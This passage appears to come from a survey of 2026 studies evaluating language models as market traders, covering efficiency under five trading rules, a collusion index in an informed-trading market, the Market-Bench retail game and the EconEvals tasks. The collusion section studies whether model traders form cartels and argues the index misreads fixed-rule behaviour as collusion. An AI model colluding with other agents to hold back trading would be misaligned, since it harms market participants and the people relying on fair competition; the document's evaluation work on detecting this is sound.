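Trading rules can also change the gap between models. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) created a market with four buyers and four sellers, each able to trade one unit per period. The buyers value a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs are 30, 45, 65 and 85. The maximum total surplus is 120, from three trades. Efficiency is the percentage of this surplus that the traders achieve.

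These values and costs stayed the same under five sets of rules:

- **Call market:** everyone submits a sealed price, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.
- **Posted offers:** sellers name prices, and each buyer accepts one or passes.
- **Posted bids:** buyers name prices, and each seller accepts one or passes.
- **Continuous double auction:** traders arrive in random order and can accept a standing offer, post their own or pass.
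- **Bilateral bargaining:** the program forms random pairs, and a pair trades if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's.

In each market, copies of one model played all eight traders. The table shows average efficiency over ten markets of five periods each.

| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | GPT-5's lead | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 5.9 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
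| Posted offers | 68.2 | 74.8 | 6.6 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Posted bids | 68.0 | 85.8 | 17.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 8.7 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 2.7 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

GPT-5 did better than GPT-5 mini under all five sets of rules. This is reasonable evidence that the higher tier has an advantage in this market. But its lead ranged from 2.7 to 17.8 points depending on the rules, a size-by-design interaction of about 15 points. Chupilkin does not give uncertainty intervals for each model, so the smaller differences between the leads may be due to chance.

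Comparisons between developers depended even more on the market's rules. Gemini trailed GPT-5 by 54 points in the continuous double auction but led it by 24 in bilateral bargaining.

The models' task depends on the market rules. In a call market, the program does the matching, so traders only need to submit reasonable prices. Three of the four models scored above 92 percent, so a better model had little room to show an advantage. In a continuous double auction, each trader has to decide whether to accept an offer now or post its own price.

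Bilateral bargaining has a lower ceiling because buyers and sellers are paired at random. Even if every pair that could profit from a trade made one, they would produce only about 84 percent of the maximum surplus on average, because some high-value buyers meet high-cost sellers. Gemini's 81 percent is therefore close to the best possible result under this rule. Evaluators should calculate such limits for each set of rules before comparing scores.

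The harness may also have affected the gaps. It counted an unreadable reply as a pass, so some of Gemini's low score in the double auction could come from formatting. It also lowered any bid above the buyer's value and raised any asking price below the seller's cost, which prevented losses that a weaker model might have made. Chupilkin does not report how often either happened for each model.

Efficiency is also a property of the whole group. A trader that holds out for a better price may earn more for its owner while reducing the total surplus. These results therefore cannot show whether GPT-5 would make more money than GPT-5 mini when the two trade in the same market.

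### A collusion index that moved while trading hardly did

A single market parameter can change the apparent result even when the rules stay fixed. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) studied two traders who both know what an asset is worth. The traders profit by buying when the price is below that value and selling when it is above, but large orders move the price against them. Other traders place random orders, which help to hide what the informed traders know. With more random trading, the market is deeper and the informed traders should place larger orders.

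The researchers measure each trader's intensity, its order divided by the asset's value. They then compare the two traders' combined intensity, B, with two benchmarks:

collusion index = (B − B_competitive) / (B_cartel − B_competitive)

The index is 0 when the traders compete as theory predicts and 1 when they hold back, as a cartel would, to maximise their joint profit. A negative value means they trade even more aggressively than theory predicts for competing traders. The table gives intensities per trader for two copies of Qwen3-8B with reasoning off.

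| Market depth | Competitive intensity | Cartel intensity | Qwen3-8B's intensity | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.80 | −5.10 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.91 | −1.16 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.93 | +1.37 |

From the shallowest market to the deepest, the benchmarks quadrupled while Qwen's intensity rose by 16 percent. The index therefore went from extreme competition to more than full collusion, even though the model's behaviour changed little.

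For two traders who always use the same intensity b, the index at market depth s is

index = 4 × (1 − 1.41 × b/s)

As s grows, this rises towards 4 whatever the traders intend. Traders who adjusted to market depth, whether they competed or colluded, would keep the same index at every depth. A large change in the index therefore suggests that the model is following a rule that ignores depth.

A cartel also needs a way to punish members that cheat. Tran and Yu tested for this by copying a running market, forcing one trader to deviate for one period in the copy, and comparing the other trader's behaviour in the two versions. With Qwen3-8B traders, the other trader did not respond to the deviation. At a depth of 2, the pair also earned slightly less than competitive traders would, so they had no cartel profit to protect.

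The same problem can create a false size trend.

| Qwen3, reasoning off | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion index, depth 0.5 | −25.71 | −5.10 | −4.81 |
| Collusion index, depth 2 | −3.40 | +1.37 | +1.23 |
| Adjustment to depth (1 is ideal) | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

An evaluator who tested only the deeper market could report that the 4B model competes while the larger two collude, but in the shallower market all three seem to compete fiercely. In the single-trader tests (last row), doubling the depth should double the trader's order, but all three models increased theirs by only about 5 to 8 percent. Size made no clear difference between 4B and 32B, although the 32B model ran with 4-bit weights.

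Turning on reasoning raised the 8B model's adjustment from 0.11 to 0.92, so the reasoning setting mattered far more than size for this skill. The model's orders were still erratic, and it earned only 45 to 60 percent of the best possible profit when trading alone.

Varying one parameter may not be enough to reveal that a model follows a fixed rule. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4-nano seems to trade about half of what it would trade alone, however many rivals it has. When Tran and Yu added a third trader, its intensity stayed at about 0.9, although the competitive level fell from 1.41 to 1.15. Its results at different depths, an index of 1.21 at a depth of 0.5 and 1.39 at a depth of 2, look like stable collusion on their own. GPT-5.5 stayed close to the competitive level in all of these tests. The difference between the two models is better explained by how well they understand the market than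 by their willingness to collude.

Units can have the same effect as depth. In a separate pricing game, the researchers multiplied all prices by ten, as if changing the currency. Qwen3-8B's price index fell from 1.86 to 0.98, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. An evaluator should therefore rerun a market with different units, depths and numbers of traders, and recalculate the benchmark for correct behaviour each time. If the model's decisions do not follow the benchmark as it changes, the index is not measuring the model's strategy.

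### Twenty retailers competing for stock

Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Market-Bench*, tested 20 models as shopkeepers in the same market. Each model starts with 22,500 units of money. In each of six steps, the models bid for limited stock in an auction, set retail prices and write an advertising slogan. Simulated buyers are more likely to notice a shop whose slogan matches their interests, and they buy from the cheapest shop they notice.

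Gemini 2.5 Pro made the largest average profit over ten runs, 36,589, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 26,104. Across developers, size predicted profit poorly. The 14B model Phi-4 earned 7,565, while the 300B version of ERNIE 4.5 earned 1,360. Three pairs of models, each from a single family, allow a closer comparison.

| Family | Smaller model's profit | Larger model's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 32B: 1,815 | 72B: 335 |
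| Qwen2.5-VL (also reads images) | 32B: 1,409 | 72B: 3,402 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 21B: −58 | 300B: 1,360 |

The larger model earned more in two of the three pairs. These differences are less than 10 percent of the starting money, and the published table does not show how much profits varied between runs, so they do not establish a reliable advantage for either size.

Profit depended mainly on getting stock. Profit had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the share of demand that a shop met, and 0.16 with how well its slogans matched the buyers. Because supply is fixed, any unit that one model wins is unavailable to the others, so a model's profit depends on its 19 rivals. A fair comparison of model sizes therefore needs the same rivals for every model, as in bargaining.

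At least one result was due to the interface. The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B earned nothing because it never produced a valid bid. Including it in a comparison of Qwen models by size would create a sharp drop at 30B that has nothing to do with business judgement. Rankings also depend on the choice of score. Gemini Pro made more money than Flash, but Flash kept a larger share of its revenue as profit (19.0 percent compared with 16.7).

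### Business tasks with a known best answer

In Market-Bench, the best bid depends on what the other models do, so nobody can say how close a model came to perfect play. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) uses three tasks in which a single agent acts for 100 periods and the researchers can calculate the best action in each one.

In the procurement task, the agent spends a budget on equipment without knowing how useful each item is. In the scheduling task, it assigns workers to jobs without knowing either side's preferences. It tries to find an arrangement in which no worker and job would both prefer each other to their current matches. In the pricing task, it sets prices without knowing demand. After each decision, the agent gets feedback that it can use in the next period.

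Newer models generally scored higher on all three tasks. The models date from May 2024 to November 2025 and come from several developers, so the trend is evidence of progress over time but does not isolate the effect of size.

The design would still suit a comparison of models of different sizes. The optimum is known, so an evaluator can tell whether two models score alike because they are equally capable or because both have reached the maximum. Each task has three levels of difficulty, and software can generate harder versions when models master the existing ones. There are also no rival models to affect the score. The agents must keep notes between periods and use tools correctly, so the evaluator would still have to log failed tool calls at each model size.

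Fish and colleagues also measure how models choose between conflicting goals, such as efficiency and equality. With each result, they report a competency score from a version of the task with one clear goal. If that score is low, the model's choices are poor evidence of its preferences. A similar check would have prevented the mistaken reading of Qwen3-8B as collusive. Trading alone, with no one to collude with, the model should have raised its intensity from 0.5 to 2 as the market deepened, but raised it only from 0.66 to 0.82.
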